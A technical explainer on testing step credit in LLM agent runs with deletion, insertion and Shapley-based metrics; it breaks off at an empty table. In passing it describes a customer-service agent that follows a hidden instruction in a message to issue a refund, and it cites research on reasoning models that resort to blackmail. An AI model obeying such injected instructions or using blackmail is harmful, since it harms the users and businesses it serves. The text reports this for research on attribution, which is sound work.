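# Deletion, insertion and sufficiency metrics for testing step credit in agent trajectories

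## Step credit and the idea of testing it by intervention

Step credit gives each step of an AI agent's run a number for how much it contributed to the run's outcome. Developers use these numbers to train agents and to work out why a run failed. Deletion, insertion and sufficiency metrics are ways to test the numbers. They come from explainable AI, the field that tries to explain why a model gives a particular output. They involve removing the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest, or keeping only those parts, and measuring how the output changes. For an agent, the parts are steps and the output is success or failure at the task.

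### One reward for many steps

An agent here is a large language model that works on a task by repeatedly taking an action, such as running a search or calling a tool, and reading the result. A trajectory is the record of one run, containing the steps in order, what the environment returned after each one, and the final outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit for language models, puts agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. It mentions one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, where agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

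Reinforcement learning trains an agent by making behaviour that earned a reward more likely. In most agent tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that it arrives only at the end, for example when a checker tests whether a bug is fixed. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, runs the same task several times, scores each run by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, and applies that score to every step of the run (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*). Suppose two runs out of eight succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so every step of a successful run gets +0.75 and every step of a failed run gets −0.25 (before rescaling by the group's standard deviation). One wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as dozens of sound steps after it. If all eight runs end the same way, every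 score is zero, as *T2SPO* (2026) points out, and the agent learns nothing from the group.

The difficulty, usually called the credit assignment problem, is much older than language models. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, trace it to Marvin Minsky, who wrote in 1961 of distributing credit for a success "among the many decisions that were involved".

One way to assign step credit is return redistribution, which spreads the final reward over the earlier steps that contributed to it. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network to predict a run's total reward from its sequence of states and actions, then credited each step with the resulting change in the prediction. If a step raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.7, it receives 0.5. They also considered dividing the prediction among the steps with integrated gradients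 or layer-wise relevance propagation, two attribution techniques from explainable AI, so research on step credit drew on that field early on. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, later applied return redistribution to reasoning models. They cut a chain of thought into segments and credit each one by how much it raises the model's own probability of producing a reference answer and a reference solution.

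Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that a redistribution which preserves each run's total reward also preserves the optimal policies, even if it puts the reward on the wrong steps. Bad credit therefore slows learning without changing what the best behaviour is. This means an agent's improvement under a credit method is only weak evidence that the method found the steps that mattered, so the credit needs to be tested separately.

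### Where the numbers come from

Most step credit comes from one of four sources. A learned critic is a second model that estimates how well a run is going before it has finished. *AgentPRM* (2025), for instance, scores each step for its promise (the chance of reaching the goal) and its progress over the previous steps. A model judge is a language model that reads the transcript and marks steps as helpful or harmful. Hindsight likelihoods compare how probable each action looks once the model has been shown how the run ended. Tan and colleagues put the successful final state into the prompt and raise the credit of actions that score above the run's average. Replay restores a run at some step, changes or repeats that step, lets the agent continue to the end, and compares success rates over many such continuations.

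Critics, judges and hindsight likelihoods all work from a record of what happened, while replay produces outcomes that were not in the record. Chenchen Zhang's survey makes the same distinction, and treats critics, judges and likelihood ratios as proxies until someone has calibrated them against an intervention or a fresh continuation.

### Credit that looks right and is wrong

In explainable AI, an attribution is a list of numbers, one for each part of an input, that divides responsibility for an output among the parts. Step credit is an attribution in this wide sense. (Ielanskyi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the question of what produced the trajectory, and keep "credit assignment" for what produced the reward.)

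Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an attribution's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assessed both in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that point to the passages behind their answers. They measured how well those passages agreed with passages that human annotators had marked, but noted that such agreement cannot establish whether the model relied on them. To test that, they erased the passages and checked whether the model's confidence fell. Step credit is faithful when it matches how an agent's steps actually cause success or failure.

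It is easy to assign credit that looks plausible but is wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, and then calls the tool that pays it out. The tool call only carried out the decision made one step earlier, though it seems the obvious step to blame. Li and colleagues describe a case where the risk is undeserved credit rather than undeserved blame. An agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On one branch, the last action determines whether the agent wins; on the other, a coin flip does, regardless of the last action. After a win on the coin-flip branch, the last action deserves no credit, even though it comes right before the reward.

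Learned critics also have a characteristic failure, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. If a late state of the environment already contains all the information relevant to the reward, a predictor can predict the reward from that state alone. The earlier action that caused that state then gets no credit.

Judges have been tested directly on the benchmark that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced, where Shah puts the best accuracy at naming the faulty step at only about 14 percent. Those judges are old by now, and newer work reports much higher scores on other benchmarks, but a high score can be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 runs of a text-game agent into which the makers of a benchmark had injected one error each. In 310 of the runs, the injection caused the agent's written reasoning to stop at the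 faulty step. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels named the right step at least 99.7 percent of the time, 41 points better than GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. When they added task-related reasoning after the error and left the error where it was, the fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. Judges without fine-tuning lost at most 9, though they had started from below 60 percent. A simple word-based classifier that saw only one step at a time, without the task, found the error in all 311 original runs, so a perfect score on this benchmark does not show that a judge understood what went wrong.

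He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, ran a cleaner experiment, because it needs no answer key. Their runs came from a coding agent that had to locate the files relevant to a bug report. They kept the judge and its instructions fixed and varied only whether the judge could see the steps after the one it was scoring. When it could, its blame moved later in 59 of 70 runs (10 more were ties), by a little over half the length of the run on average. The runs were the same, so the shift can only come from what the judge saw. With the full view, 90 percent of the judge's picks were steps that opened or revealed a correct file, compared with 41 percent of steps overall. These picks look sensible because they are relevant to the task, but that doesn't show that they changed the outcome. Human labels don't show this either, since annotators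 may all agree that a step was defective when it had no identifiable effect on the result.

### Why logs are not enough

Reading the logs more carefully cannot, in general, reveal whether a step deserves credit, as a small construction in Chenchen Zhang's survey shows. An agent takes action 1 if a fair coin lands heads and action 0 if it lands tails. The log leaves out the coin, and every run succeeds. If action 1 always works but action 0 would have failed on heads, choosing action 1 raises the chance of success by one half. If instead action 0 always works but action 1 would have failed on tails, choosing action 1 lowers it by one half. Both cases produce the same logs, so no method that sees only the history, the action and the reward can tell whether action 1 deserves credit or blame.

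An intervention solves this problem by making the other action happen. The experimenter sets a step, whatever the agent would have done, and observes the outcome. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, gives the standard procedure for agents. The experimenter restores the history before a step, executes either the original action or an alternative, and lets the same unchanged agent continue to the end, repeating this many times. The difference in success rate between the two actions is the measured effect of the step. This effect is always relative to what the experimenter puts in the step's place (nothing, a null action, a fresh sample or another action), and different replacements measure different quantities.

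### A run with four steps

A small example with known numbers illustrates the remaining definitions. An agent has to report a figure from a database. It logs in (step A), finds the record in one source (step B), finds the same record in a second source (step C), and checks the format of its answer (step D).

Let $S$ be any set of these steps, and let $v(S)$ be the probability that the run succeeds when the experimenter keeps the steps in $S$ and replaces the rest. Shah uses the same function, with the probability of a bad outcome in place of success. In the example,

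$$v(S) = 0.10 + 0.80\cdot[\text{A and at least one of B, C are in } S] + 0.05\cdot[\text{D is in } S],$$

where a bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and as 0 otherwise. The full run succeeds with probability 0.95. With replacements in all four places the agent still gets lucky one time in ten.

The leave-one-out effect of a step is the fall in success probability when the experimenter replaces that step and keeps all the others, $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{all but } i)$. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, define the local contribution of an event the same way. Replacing A lowers the probability to 0.15, an effect of 0.80. Replacing D lowers it to 0.90, an effect of 0.05. The two searches, B and C, each have an effect of zero, because when one is replaced the other still supplies the record.

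That zero correctly measures what this run would have lost without B, but it is misleading because replacing B and C together lowers the chance of success by 0.80. The interaction between steps is the difference between their joint effect and the sum of their separate effects, and here it is the whole 0.80. The effect of a step therefore depends on which other steps are in the run. If the agent had not taken step C, the run would have had the same 0.95 chance of success, but the leave-one-out effect of B would have been 0.80 instead of 0.

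Interactions can also inflate single-step effects. Shah considers a failure that happens only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either one prevents it, so each step looks fully responsible and the two effects add up to about twice the total effect. If the experimenter instead measures each step while the other varies freely, both can look irrelevant.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by averaging. Start with every step replaced, restore the steps one at a time in some order, and note how much the success probability rises as each one comes back. A step's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders. For a run of $n$ steps,

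$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the steps in $S$ come back before step $i$. In the order A, B, C, D, restoring A adds nothing yet, B adds 0.80, C adds nothing and D adds 0.05. In the order B, C, A, D it is A that adds the 0.80. Over all 24 orders, A collects the 0.80 whenever it comes after at least one search, which is two thirds of the time, so its value is about 0.533. B collects it only when it comes after A and before C, one order in six, for a value of about 0.133. C gets the same by symmetry, and D gets 0.05 in every order.

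These values sum to 0.85, which equals $v(\text{all}) - v(\text{none})$. Shapley values always sum to this difference, a property known as efficiency. The leave-one-out effects also sum to 0.85 here, but only because A is credited with the entire 0.80 and the searches with nothing. Li and colleagues add that the Shapley value is the only division that is efficient, treats interchangeable steps alike and gives nothing to a step that never changes the outcome.

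The drawback is the amount of computation. Four steps make 16 sets, and each further step doubles the number, so an exact calculation is infeasible for a run of 64 turns. Shah therefore samples orders at random, and checked the estimate on an artificial task built so that two steps jointly cause a failure and a third is harmless. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, and their sum was 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. The meaning of the average is also open to question, because some of the sets that go into it describe strange runs, such as one that drops a login but keeps the search for a record behind it.

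Now suppose that two credit methods, X and Y, have each scored this run. How they arrived at their numbers does not matter.

| Step | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Credit from X | Credit from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: log in | 0.80 | 0.533 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B: find the record, first source | 0 | 0.133 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C: find the record, second source | 0 | 0.133 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| D: check the format | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

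Each method's credits sum to 1, the reward for a successful run, but the measured effects sum to 0.85. The sizes are therefore not directly comparable, so the first thing to compare is the order of the steps. X ranks them A, B, C, D. Y ranks them A, D, B, C, where B and C are tied and B is placed first.

Both methods rank the login first, but they disagree about the format check, which Y ranks above both searches and X ranks below them. Removing the format check lowers this run's success probability by 0.05, while removing either search alone does not lower it, which supports Y's ranking. But a run that keeps the login and the format check and loses both searches succeeds only 15 percent of the time, which supports X's. Deletion and insertion curves, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and rank correlation turn such evidence into scores, which this report will use to compare X and Y.

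## What it means to delete or restore a step

All of these scores are computed from $v(S)$, which depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing steps. With an image classifier, the experimenter can paint a pixel grey and rerun the classifier without changing the rest of the picture. But a step in an agent's run changes what comes after it. A login opens a session, a search adds text to the agent's context, and an edit changes a file on disk. So an experimenter who removes a step also has to decide what to do with its effects and whether the agent may react to its absence.

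There are many ways to remove a feature, even from an ordinary model. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods differ in only three choices: how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine, and how they summarise the effect. To remove a feature, a method might set it to zero or a default value, average over values from the data, or train a separate model without it. Covert et al. argue that the only option consistent with the rules of probability is to average over the values the feature could take given the remaining features.

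Sampling a replacement conditional on all the other steps works badly for agent trajectories, because the later steps are evidence about the missing one. If a search behind a login succeeded, somebody almost certainly logged in, so the replacement for a deleted login step would nearly always be another login, and the deletion would show almost no effect. Agent researchers instead use replacements that depend only on the history before the step, or that don't depend on the trajectory at all.

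### Cutting the text and scoring again

The cheapest method leaves the environment alone. The experimenter cuts the step out of the transcript and asks the model how likely it now finds the action that it took. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, do this with the log-probability of one recorded action. Their "drop" score for a sentence is the fall in log-probability when they cut it from the context. Their "hold" score is the log-probability given that sentence alone, minus the log-probability given the full context. For whole steps, they reveal the transcript piece by piece and credit each piece $C_i$ with the gain it brings to the recorded action $a$:

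$$g_i = \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

In one of the eight constructed runs, a financial assistant instructed to be frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The step with the largest gain is an earlier message in which the user reported buying an expensive laptop against the assistant's advice and profiting from the purchase.

*TreeHCA* (2026) uses the same subtraction as a training signal, but scores a reference answer instead of the recorded action. A turn's credit is the change in the answer's average log-probability per token. Because the turn includes the tool's response, the credit covers both the decision to search and what the search returned.

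Restoring steps in their original order ensures that every partial transcript is a history that really occurred. But when two steps are redundant, the earlier one gets all the credit, as happened with steps B and C when the four steps were restored in this order.

Another version has the model choose its next action again. *AGORA* (2026) removes one past step from the history and labels it as important if the next action changes. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) draws 16 next actions with the full history and 16 without the earlier reasoning that a model judge had marked as waste, then tests whether the two groups differ. On SWE-bench Verified, they differed significantly at 3.0 percent of turns. Removing all earlier reasoning raised this to 25.0 percent. There was no detectable difference at the remaining turns, although 16 draws per group can detect only fairly large shifts.

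These methods measure whether the model still needs to read about a step, which is different from whether the run needed the step to happen. If the experimenter cuts the login from the transcript of the four-step run, the database session is still open and the recorded searches still have their results, so the login looks unimportant. The result also depends on when in the run the experimenter tests the model. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compares model calls with and without an early plan in the context. In its tests with Llama models, keeping the plan mattered much less once both versions included the same single action and observation. Presumably the plan had already shaped that action, so the model no longer had to read it.

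Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, measured how far the score a text gets on its own can differ from the effect of re-running the agent without it. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia. For each document it read, they checked whether the document alone helped a fresh model answer the question. They then deleted the document and let the agent continue from that point. One question was which party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. One passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, without mentioning a party. It did not help the fresh model, but when it was deleted, the agent never learned whom to search for.

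Over 23,322 documents, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.026, so they were practically unrelated. But only 3.3 percent of the documents helped the fresh model at all, so that measure could hardly rank them, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out. When they replaced it with retrieval scores, which are more evenly spread, the correlation was still only −0.016. The re-run measure also looks noisy. Deleting a document improved the answer by about 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the deletions that hurt may have done so by chance. The result is good evidence that a document's value in isolation cannot substitute for re-execution, but weaker evidence that the re-run scores are right.

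### Putting in a null action

Re-executing a trajectory without one of its steps requires choosing what replaces that step. Liu and Li write the replacement as an empty event, $\varnothing$, but in practice it has to take some form, such as a skipped turn, a command that does nothing, or an error message. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) deletes turns from the memory of working coding agents and leaves a one-line note in place of each. An agent can read the note and act on it, so the note is itself an intervention.

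The numbers in the four-step example are easiest to read as the effects of replacing a step with a null action. When the login is replaced and the other three steps go ahead as recorded, success falls by 0.80.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) rejects removal because it puts the agent in situations that its own policy would not produce. If success then falls, the cause could be either the missing step or the unfamiliar situation. This objection is serious for an agent that has never seen an empty turn, but weaker where doing nothing is an ordinary action, as in many games.

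### Causal Agent Replay and the redrawn step

Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, mainly generates the decision again with the same model and history, so it doesn't have to define what "nothing" means for a deleted step.

The tool treats a run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables where each one follows from earlier ones plus chance. The state $s_k$ is everything the agent has in front of it at step $k$: the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all messages so far. The policy draws an action $a_k$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_k)$, the environment returns an observation $o_k$, and a scoring function supplied by the user turns the whole run into an outcome $y$ between 0 and 1. An intervention changes one part of this system, after which the agent decides everything downstream afresh. There are five:

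- `do_resample` draws the action at step $k$ again from the same policy.
- `do_action` forces a particular action.
- `do_observation` replaces what the tool returned.
- `do_context` edits the history that the agent sees at step $k$.
- `do_policy` swaps in a different model from step $k$ onward.

Shah calls the redraw the null intervention because the agent and its information stay the same and only chance differs. To score step $k$, the tool replays the run many times with a redraw at that step and compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the recorded run. It reports a confidence interval for each effect.

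Redrawing step $k$ also redraws every step after it. An irrelevant early step can therefore show a large effect, because the decisive later step may go differently when it is redrawn. To address this, Shah selects the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero, called the point of commitment. Redrawing steps after that point no longer rescues the run. To compute Shapley values, the tool holds the steps in $S$ at their recorded actions and redraws the rest.

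Shah tested the commitment rule, like the Shapley estimates, on an artificial model with planted effects. Only the second of its three steps mattered. The rule picked that step, and redrawing the third step had no significant effect. Both tests show that the estimators work when the assumptions hold. They provide little evidence about real agents, because the models had only three steps and the tool's demonstrations use mocked tools without side effects.

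A redraw measures how much the outcome depended on chance in one decision, which can be very different from how much it depended on the step itself. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning step that computes part of an expression. The answer may be wrong without that step, but if the model would always compute it, a redraw will show no effect.

Replacing a step with a null action can rank steps differently from redrawing it. Suppose the agent in the four-step run would log in 98 times out of 100 if it decided again, but would check the format only half the time. With the other steps held, the expected drop from redrawing is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016 for the login and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the format check. The format check therefore ranks above the login under a redraw, even though the login is 16 times as important under a null action.

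If the policy always makes the same choice at a step, every redraw returns the recorded action and the measured effect is exactly zero, however decisive the step was. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the action, because a zero effect is uninformative if the action never changed. He and his colleagues first check how varied the redrawn actions are. If they are all the same, they substitute a different action and execute it in the real environment. For reasoning chains, *Thought Anchors* (2025) keeps only the redrawn sentences whose meaning differs from the original, since some positions in a chain are so constrained that the model tends to write the same thing again.

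### Holding the later steps or letting the agent decide again

Mahale distinguishes three ways to handle the steps after a replaced step, whatever the replacement is. The agent can decide them again with fresh randomness, as in Causal Agent Replay. It can decide them again with the random numbers from the recorded run, so that they change only if their inputs change. Or the experimenter can keep the recorded actions.

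Mahale compared the three on an artificial chain of four steps, each of which comes out as 0 or 1. Steps 0 and 2 are coin flips that nothing depends on. Step 1 is a retrieval, also a coin flip. Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval 90 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was 1. Redrawing each step changes the expected outcome as follows:

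| Redrawn step | Later steps: fresh randomness | Later steps: same randomness | Later steps: pinned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 2: irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh randomness, an irrelevant step gets exactly the same score as the retrieval. Mahale proved that this happens on every run of the chain, so more replays would not help. Shah's commitment rule is meant to address this problem, and it selected the tool call on all 60 recorded runs. Under the same randomness, the retrieval had the largest effect in 52 of the 60.

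Mahale does not treat this as an error in Shah's rule, because the rule locates where the outcome became inevitable, while the other measure identifies whose own action made the difference. But the result fits poorly with Shah's motivating example, in which the tool call that paid out a refund merely carried out an earlier decision. On Mahale's chain, the rule would pass over the tool call only if the call copied the retrieval every time, and even a 10 percent chance of deviating is enough for the rule to select it.

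Using the same randomness also has problems. On about one run in ten, the retrieval's direct effect and its effect through the tool call cancel out, so the retrieval too scores exactly zero. Using the same randomness is also hard with language models, because once two contexts differ, the same random number can pick different words. Even identical contexts can produce different outputs. Mahale cites a measurement in which 1,000 completions of one prompt, with random sampling switched off, contained 80 different texts.

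Pinning isolates a step's direct effect but creates unlikely histories. In the replays where the redraw changed the retrieval, the policy would have produced the pinned tool call only about 10 percent of the time. If the tool call copied the retrieval 99 percent of the time, that figure would fall to 1 percent. The more closely the pinned step depends on the step the experimenter changed, the less plausible the run becomes.

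With a real environment, pinning may not be possible, because a recorded click on the third link of one page has no clear meaning on another. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a web agent had to continue without the action it had first chosen. One step later, the agent picked the same action in the original and altered runs only 28.1 percent of the time. The pages it reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical vocabulary.

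In the four-step run, $v(S)$ holds the kept steps at their recorded actions. If the agent could decide again after a null action at the login, it would probably log in on the next turn, and most of the 0.80 effect would disappear. The 0.80 measures how much the recorded later steps needed the login, while the smaller effect measures how much this agent would have lost by skipping a turn. Both are legitimate effects, but a credit method that matches one will look wrong when tested against the other.

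### Contradictions and repairs

An experimenter can also replace a step with a specific alternative. He et al. execute the alternative and use its real tool output. They never invent an output, because the test would then measure the effect of an observation rather than of an action. Researchers on one other project choose alternatives to break a sound run, while those on another choose them to fix a failed one.

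Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, replaces a reasoning step with its contradiction, lets the agent continue, and scores the step by how much the final answer changes:

$$\phi = 1 - \text{similarity}(\text{original answer}, \text{new answer}).$$

The experiment flipped the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A second model then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. The average change was 0.03 on science questions and 0.06 on general knowledge, but 0.33 on mathematics. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the stated reasoning has no influence on the answer. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper describes its dataset as 500 queries in one place and 30 audited traces in another.

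The conclusion is also stronger than the method supports. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original answer. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the step never mattered or that the agent corrected the contradiction. An agent that relies heavily on its reasoning and checks it carefully would also score close to zero.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found related problems with unnatural edits. They studied four reasoning models in a scenario where a model may resort to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail. The models also tended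 to bring back ideas that the experimenters had removed, so Macar and colleagues counted how many times they had to resample the reasoning before an idea stopped reappearing. Planning sentences were hard to remove, but removing them from the whole chain had large effects.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) instead start from a failed run and use a language model to propose three small corrections to each step. A step scores 1 if at least one of its corrections turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Across four benchmarks, they repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 percent).

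The experimenters could run the corrected version for only 201 of those repairs, all on a Python programming benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted whether the correction would have worked, so the score is partly that model's opinion. The definition also favors steps that are easy to fix. A correction to the last step may contain the right answer, whatever went wrong earlier, and asking for ten corrections instead of three could only raise the number of steps that score 1. The score is fine for finding useful repairs, but it is less suitable as a reference for testing step credit, because it identifies where a run could have been rescued and its values of 0 or 1 leave most steps tied.

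The same step can therefore score low in *Project Ariadne*, because the agent recovers from a contradiction, and high in *CausalFlow*, because a good correction would have saved a failed run. Neither score measures the step's leave-one-out effect under a null action.

### Why restoring is harder than deleting

A deletion test starts with the real run and replaces one step at a time. An insertion test starts with every step replaced and restores the steps in order of credit, so its first points come from the runs that differ most from the real one. Method Y ranks the steps A, D, B, C, so after two restorations the run contains a login and a format check on an answer that isn't based on any record. A method that ranked B first would start by restoring a database search by an agent that had never logged in. Of the 16 possible sets of steps, six contain a search without a login.

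The experimenter can restore such a search in two ways, and both are unsatisfactory. If the experimenter executes the search, the database rejects it, so this restores the command but not the useful step from the recorded run. Pasting in the recorded result makes the record appear without a login, which is the kind of invented observation that He and colleagues rule out. The formula for $v(S)$ in the example follows the first method, so restoring a search without a login adds nothing.

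In general, a kept set of $k$ steps is guaranteed to be a possible history only if it is the first $k$ steps of the run. A credit method will almost never rank the steps of a 64-step run in the order they happened, so most points on an insertion curve are histories that no agent would produce. Deletion curves have the same problem at later points, but their early points are close to the real run.

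Redrawing the missing steps, as Causal Agent Replay does, makes the histories more natural because each redrawn action fits what came before it, but the kept actions are still forced. Redrawing also means that the insertion curve starts at the agent's usual success rate, because keeping no steps and redrawing all of them amounts to a new attempt at the task. If the agent usually succeeds 90 percent of the time, the curve can rise by at most 10 percentage points.

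### The evidence from image classifiers

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied how the choice of replacement affects deletion scores for images, where the replacement is easiest to control. They computed scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs, using a standard image classifier (ResNet50). They replaced the most important pixels with zeros, average values, random noise and shuffled neighbouring pixels, among other replacements. The ranking of the methods depended so strongly on the replacement that someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method.

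Insertion rankings were much more stable than deletion rankings across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the classifier's training images. They found that 80 percent of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly natural. They suggest that insertion mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image look natural again, whichever replacement is used. On a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, deletion was just as unreliable and insertion was also slightly unstable.

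The best deletion order depends on the replacement even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Setting feature $i$ to zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the best order sorts the features by $w_i x_i$. Four of the attribution methods (gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE) produce exactly this order. If the experimenter instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes by $w_i/2$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$, so the best order depends only on the weights. With feature values of 10 and 1 and weights of 1 and 3, zeroing changes the output by 10 and 3, while noise changes it by 0.5 and 1.5, which reverses the order.

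Picard and colleagues name saliency and SmoothGrad, which score features by their weights, as the best methods under noise. That result looks backwards, because their noise is positive on average and so raises the output for features with positive weights. Removing the features with the smallest weights first would then give the lowest deletion score. The result does hold if the noise is negative on average. In both cases the best order differs from the best order when features are replaced with zeros, which is the point of the proof. Picard and colleagues also show that in a linear model the same methods are best for insertion and deletion, so nothing in the formula makes insertion more stable.

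A better replacement is hard to find because the ones that removed more information also produced less natural images. Filling the gap with a generative model can put back the information that was deleted. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the experimenter deletes the snow, the generative model uses the rest of the winter scene to fill the gap with snow again.

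The linear argument applies to agents because nothing in it is specific to pixels. The login and format check already swapped places when a redraw replaced the null action. A redrawn step also resembles the repainted snow, since the model tends to restore what the experimenter removed. Both *Thought Anchors* and Macar and colleagues report this in reasoning chains.

The 80 percent figure is for images. Insertion scores for agents plausibly also come mostly from unnatural histories, given how unlikely the pinned tool call was in Mahale's chain, but this is an inference. An experimenter with access to the model's probabilities could check it by recording how likely the agent was to take each kept action in the altered history.

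An agent can redo a deleted step, unlike a classifier, which cannot recover a greyed-out pixel. For example, an agent that finds itself logged out can log in again. If the agent is free to choose new actions after the deletion, a small deletion effect may only show that it recovered, and the experimenter has to read the replayed runs to find out.

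## Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the success probability as the experimenter replaces steps in order of credit, highest first, and an insertion curve plots it as the steps are restored in the same order. If the credit is right, the probability should fall early on the deletion curve and rise early on the insertion curve, so a smaller area under the deletion curve and a larger area under the insertion curve are better. Both areas depend on the replacement rule, which is the null action in all the four-step figures below.

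### From pixels to steps

The curves come from image classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted to compare heatmaps, which colour each pixel by its importance to a classifier, without asking people which heatmap looked right. They ranked blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, overwrote them with random noise from the most relevant block down, and recorded the classifier's score $f$ after each block. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ blocks, their summary is the average drop over the first $L$ blocks,

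$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

averaged again over all images. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a high value is good. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7 percent of the image, so the order of the remaining blocks had no influence on the result.

Samek and colleagues also removed blocks in random order as a baseline. On photographs from the collection that supplied the classifier's training data, heatmaps built from the classifier's gradient beat the random order, at least for the first blocks. On a second collection, with the same classifier, they did worse than random. The researchers think the gradient was unreliable there because the images lay outside what the classifier had learned.

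Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the deletion and insertion scores their usual form. They kept changing pixels until every pixel had changed, plotted the class probability against the fraction changed, from 0 to 1, and took the area under the curve. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant value. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because a classifier can mistake an oval patch of real pixels on a plain background for a balloon. They compared four explanation methods on two classifiers, and on each classifier deletion and insertion ranked the methods in the same order.

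Researchers still use the curves on language models, sometimes with the meaning of high and low areas reversed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes or restores 5 percent of the tokens at a time and plots the probability that the prediction flips. A good attribution then has a high deletion area and a low insertion area. The same reversal happens with agents if the vertical axis shows the probability of failure.

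### Drawing the curves for a run

For a run with $n$ steps, the procedure is as follows.

1. Sort the steps by credit, highest first. Break ties at random, and average over several tie-breaks if there are many.
2. For deletion, start with the full run and replace the top step, then the top two, and so on until every step is gone. For insertion, start with every step replaced and restore them in the same order.
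3. At each of the $n+1$ points, replay the run $K$ times and take the share of successes as the estimate of $v(S)$.
4. Spread the points evenly from 0 to 1, join them with straight lines, and take the area underneath.

If $S_k$ is the set of kept steps at point $k$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}v(S_0) + v(S_1) + \dots + v(S_{n-1}) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(S_n)\Bigr].$$

A third variant removes steps in order of credit, starting with the lowest. Samek and colleagues call this "least relevant first" and expect the score to stay high until near the end, so a large area under the curve is good. They used the gap between this curve and the ordinary deletion curve to choose among ways of overwriting pixels.

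With steps, the variant usually adds no new information. If method X ranks the steps A, B, C, D, removing them from the bottom leaves A, B and C, then A and B, then A, then nothing. These are the sets on X's insertion curve in reverse order. The areas under the two curves are equal if both use the same replacement rule and success depends only on which steps remain.

### The curves for X and Y

Method Y ranks the steps A, D, B, C. The success probabilities along the four curves follow directly from the formula for $v(S)$:

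| Steps replaced or restored | Deletion, X | Deletion, Y | Insertion, X | Insertion, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
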